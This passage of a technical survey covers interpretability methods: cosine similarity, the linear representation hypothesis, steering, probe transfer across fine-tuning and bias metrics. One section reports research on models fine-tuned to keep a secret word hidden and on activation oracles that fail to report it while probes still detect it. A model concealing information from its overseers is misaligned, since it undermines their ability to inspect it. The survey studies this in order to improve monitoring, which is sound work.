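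Cosine similarities between embeddings can change even when the model's predictions do not. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that give every user and every item, such as a film, a vector, and predict from the dot product whether the user will choose the item. If one coordinate is doubled in every film's vector and halved in every user's vector, the dot products and recommendations stay the same, but the cosine similarities between films change. One common training objective penalises only the product of the user and item tables, so training does not determine which version of the vectors the model learns.

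Suppose the four points from earlier are films. The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0.98, and between $a$ and $c$ it is −0.98. If we multiply every film's second coordinate by 20 and divide every user's by 20, these cosines become −0.60 and 0.60. The film most similar to $a$ is now $c$ instead of $b$, but every user still gets the same recommendations.

In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues show that one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common objective penalises the two embedding tables separately. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

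The same freedom exists inside a language model wherever two vectors are used only through their dot product. Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that multiplying the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose changes nothing the model computes. Common ways of encoding a token's position reduce this freedom but don't remove it. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses cosines between keys to decide which tokens to drop, so two versions of a model that compute the same function could drop different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines can explain why the method works, but not that it works.

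They also list which quantities survive which changes. These are some of them:

| Change to all the vectors | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Rank, and whether a linear probe can separate two classes |
| Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift | Also nearest neighbours, and cosines between directions |
| Rotation and a shift | Also distances, and the length of a steering vector |

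A trained model has one particular set of weights, so its cosines are facts about that model, whatever other versions are possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a fact may be specific to a single training run. Anyone making a broader claim has to check that the fact recurs across runs, and in the knowledge graph experiments by Méroué and colleagues, nearest neighbours often did not recur.

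Cosines between activations can also mislead systematically. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements, even after accounting for words with several meanings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given text embedding model.

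### From word analogies to the linear representation hypothesis

Word analogies are the best-known finding about embeddings to be carried over to activations. If "queen" minus "king" is about the same vector as "woman" minus "man", there seems to be a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea, and holds that a neural network represents concepts as directions in its activations.

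The original finding was less general than it seemed. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one with more kinds of relation. They also argue that the hypothesis that concepts are directions is usually too vague to test. The claim that *all* concepts are directions has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, but no counterexample can refute the claim that *some* are. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, concept and data.

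For one layer, there is a proof that connects analogies, probes and steering. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the way a language model computes its output. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final activation for a text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ the output vector of a possible next word $y$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

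This has the same form as skip-gram's formula for neighbouring words. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the denominator:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the analogy holds for the output vectors, every such difference is a positive multiple of one direction $\bar\gamma$, so the log-odds of the female word are a positive multiple of $\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$. This dot product is a linear probe with weights $\bar\gamma$ that needs no training.

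The same equation describes the effect of steering. Adding a vector $\bar\lambda$ to the activation raises the log-odds by a multiple of $\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$. To change only gender, $\bar\lambda$ must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the directions for concepts that should stay the same, such as language.

A small example shows that the probe's direction generally isn't the right one to add. Let the output vectors be

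$$\text{king}=(0,0),\quad \text{queen}=(1,1),\quad \text{roi}=(0,1),\quad \text{reine}=(1,2)$$

where "roi" and "reine" are French for king and queen. The direction for gender is (1, 1), and the direction from English to French is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the log-odds of the female word by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of French by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the first by 1 and leaves the language alone.

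To find such a vector in a real model, Park and colleagues assume that concepts which can vary independently are uncorrelated across the words of the vocabulary. This leads them to

$$\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors. In the example, the formula gives (4, 0), which is the right direction. The covariance of the activations did a similar job earlier, when it turned the best detector back into the mean difference. Both matrices convert a probe's weights into a vector that can be added to an activation, and both conversions stay consistent under a change of basis. Simply reusing the probe's weights as a steering vector does not.

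Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish direction computed only from word pairs separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. When they shifted the model's activations along the gender direction after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually left the top five.

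At the last layer, the inference from analogies to activations is sound if the output vectors have the assumed structure. The readout there is a dot product, and the interventions worked. The proof does not cover earlier layers, whose activations pass through further nonlinear processing before they reach the output vectors. Lee and colleagues report that both probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from the way training matches the log-odds of words, but as Lee and colleagues note, that analysis also concerns the final layer. Evidence for a direction in a middle layer therefore has to come from experiments on that layer.

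Park and colleagues found that directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular once they took the covariance into account, as their theory predicts. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. If so, it is weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. The objection doesn't affect the derivation above or the steering results. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

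*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes two uses of "linear", for features that a layer stores as directions and for features that a weighted sum can extract. When a layer adds up many overlapping directions, a nonlinear readout can recover more of the features than a linear one. A linear probe can therefore fail on a concept that has a direction, even when the labels are well chosen.

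### Next-token prediction as link prediction

The output formula can be read as link prediction in a graph. Each text and each possible next word is a node, and an edge runs from a text to the word that follows it. The model predicts these edges from dot products between text vectors and word vectors, much as HOPE uses source and target vectors. A probe takes a single vector and returns a label, so it resembles node classification. Link scores are a poor predictor of how well graph embeddings do at other tasks, so one might expect success at next-token prediction to be a poor predictor of how well probes will do.

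The analogy fails in several places. Only the last layer's activations go into a dot product with the output vectors, while earlier activations go into another layer. A graph embedding can learn a vector for each node because the set of nodes is fixed, but nearly every long text is new, so a language model has to compute a text's vector from its words. Someone using a graph embedding can also replace the dot product with a trained classifier if that predicts links better. The dot product can't be replaced this way in a language model, because training fits the model's activations and output vectors to each other, and together they produce every word it writes.

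The comparisons of DeepWalk and VERSE are therefore a reason to test both readouts on a language model, but not evidence of what the test would find.

### The best layer depends on the readout

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested language model activations as text embeddings. It took vectors from every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, and scored them on 32 MTEB classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

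The best layer is repeatedly near the middle of the model. Luck alone wouldn't produce that pattern, although an intermediate layer will sometimes beat the last one by luck because there are many intermediate layers and only one last layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise while keeping most of the useful information, and that the last layer can become too specialised to the model's training task.

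The finding that middle layers give better text embeddings does not show that they are better for the model itself. The output vectors are applied only to the last layer's activations, which training has made suitable for them. The result is a good guide to choosing a layer for text embeddings, but only a hint about where to start when steering the model, because the best layer for clustering texts may not be the best one for changing what the model writes.

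### High probe accuracy, low rank at the output

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, directly compared a probe with the model's own output layer. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words, such as "leaf", secret. Some copies gave hints about the word, while others refused to discuss it. Linear probes on the copies' activations identified the secret word, or the absence of one, with over 98% accuracy at every layer and for every kind of prompt they tested, compared with about 17% for guessing.

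They also applied the model's output vectors to the average change that fine-tuning had made at layer 18. The secret word ranked high when the copies gave hints. When they refused or answered unrelated questions, it often ranked much lower, in some cases close to chance, although the probes were still almost perfect there.

The contrast was sharper in activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about the copies' activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became unusually bad at reporting "leaf". A probe on the oracle's layer 33 activations still identified the secret word 93% of the time when the copies were giving hints. But when the oracle examined a hint-giving "leaf" copy, its output vectors gave "leaf" a median rank of 8,788. For an oracle trained on the original model, the corresponding probe accuracy was 94% and the median rank was 3.

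There are two reasons for caution. First, examples from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test data of the main probes, so the probes may have recognised the copy instead of the word. Their accuracy on prompts like "What is 15 times 27?", where the word plays no role, makes this plausible. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this but report that probes also transferred between copies trained in different ways to hide the same word. Second, the output vectors rank candidates for the next token. A model can use "leaf" to produce a hint about trees while giving the word itself a low probability, so a low rank doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept.

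An intervention by Bersia and Gaintseva helps show where the oracle fails. When they removed the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracles, the probability of the right word rose more, and more consistently, than when they removed it from other layers. Removing it from the early layers didn't help. This supports their view that the information was present and that training had changed how the oracle turned it into words.

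### Bias scores and the choice of inputs

In research on bias, the readout and the inputs can both differ from those of the final task. For example, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) can measure whether words for men have higher cosine similarity with words about careers than words for women do. Researchers long assumed that lowering this score would make systems that use the vectors fairer.

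To check this, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias of word2vec and fastText vectors, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then froze the vectors and trained systems on them to detect hate speech and to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how much more often the systems made mistakes about one group than another.

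WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with unfair mistakes across the tests. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation when the system used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. The correlation with how much hate speech the systems missed was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had rebalanced the text. For Spanish hate speech, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

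Part of the problem was that WEAT and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. A likely reason is that a hate speech detector applies trained weights to whole tweets, while WEAT averages cosines between single words. Even for pronouns, vectors with a WEAT score of zero gave a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

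The choice of inputs matters just as much for language models. An earlier study reported a strong correlation between a bias score computed from a model's representations and bias in the model's results, but it measured both on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the representation score on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews later work and notes that such a score can change without changing the model's behaviour.

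Inputs can also change during normal use. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that when a model's answers on a topic change during a conversation, the linear representation of questions about that topic can flip. This happens even if researchers replay an invented conversation as though the model had taken part in it. A probe validated on single questions could therefore give reversed answers later in a conversation.

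### Whether probes survive fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune a language model many times after its initial training, and building new probes for every version would be expensive. Reusing a probe on a later version raises a milder form of the problem with applying findings about embeddings to activations. The two versions have the same number of dimensions and similar weights, but the directions the probe reads may have shifted, and later layers may now use them differently.

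Probes often still work after the model they were trained on is trained further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* finds this for probes that detect harmful requests when a base model is turned into a reasoning model by distillation (training on another model's outputs), even though the relevant direction moves. It also cites an earlier study in which probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

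A probe can still separate two classes well after a large rotation if they were far apart to begin with. Suppose the class averages are six standard deviations apart, and fine-tuning turns the line between them by 60° without changing the spread. Along the old probe's direction, the gap shrinks by half, to three standard deviations. For normal distributions, that still gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the gap started at one standard deviation, the same rotation would lower the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64.

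The position of the token also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on six model families, before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Performance was measured by $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe between the base and post-trained versions lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, although the drop reached 0.54 in the top layers of one model.

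At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partially. Their average $d'$ in the upper third of the layers was at most 2.0 (an AUROC of about 0.92), and it was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts. Probes trained and tested on the same version of a model still worked at this position, though in four of the six model families they did less well after post-training on at least one set of texts. *Represented but misread* concludes that post-training mostly left the representation of the text unchanged and reorganised how the model reads it out. A probe that still works on the text is therefore poor evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the information as the base model did.

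If a probe fails after fine-tuning, the concept's representation may only have moved within the activation space. Leask and Al Moubayed built probes that still work after changes of basis and shifts, and showed that these simple transformations explain part of some failures. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that a linear map can carry most of a probe's performance even between different models. Similar problems arise with sparse autoencoders. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reviews work in which autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse in three model families, and did poorly on an early Gemma model.

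*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checks for drift by fitting truth probes to 1,600 statements using the original model, keeping only the layers where the training AUROC is at least 0.95, and then scoring the same frozen probes on the activations of each fine-tuned version. If the frozen probes do badly, training a new probe on labelled examples can help show why, as with any probe that fails on new data.

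The cases in this section call for different conditions and tests:

| Finding | Condition for it to carry over | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier separates two classes of embeddings | The activations make the same distinction on the inputs of interest; the basis doesn't matter | Train a probe on the activations, with control labels and word baselines |
| Vectors with a high cosine have similar meanings | Training fixes the relative scale of the dimensions, and later layers respond to angles | Compare cosines with human judgements, and across training runs |
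| Pairs of words differ by a constant vector | The layer is the last one, or later layers respond to the direction in a nearly linear way | Add the direction, and check that the concept changes while unrelated ones don't |
| A method that predicts links well classifies nodes badly | None is known; the analogy only suggests what to test | Apply a probe and the model's output vectors to the same activations |
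| A middle layer gives the best text embeddings | Later layers use the same features as the embedding tasks | Steer or ablate at several layers and compare the effects on the output |
| A bias score is high | The score uses the task's own words and a similar readout | Change the bias, then measure mistakes for each group on the task |
| A probe detects a concept almost perfectly | Later layers depend on the same direction | Ablate the direction and compare with random directions |
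| A probe works on the base model | Fine-tuning leaves enough of the concept along the old direction at that token position | Score the frozen probe on labelled activations from the new version, and repeat the intervention there |
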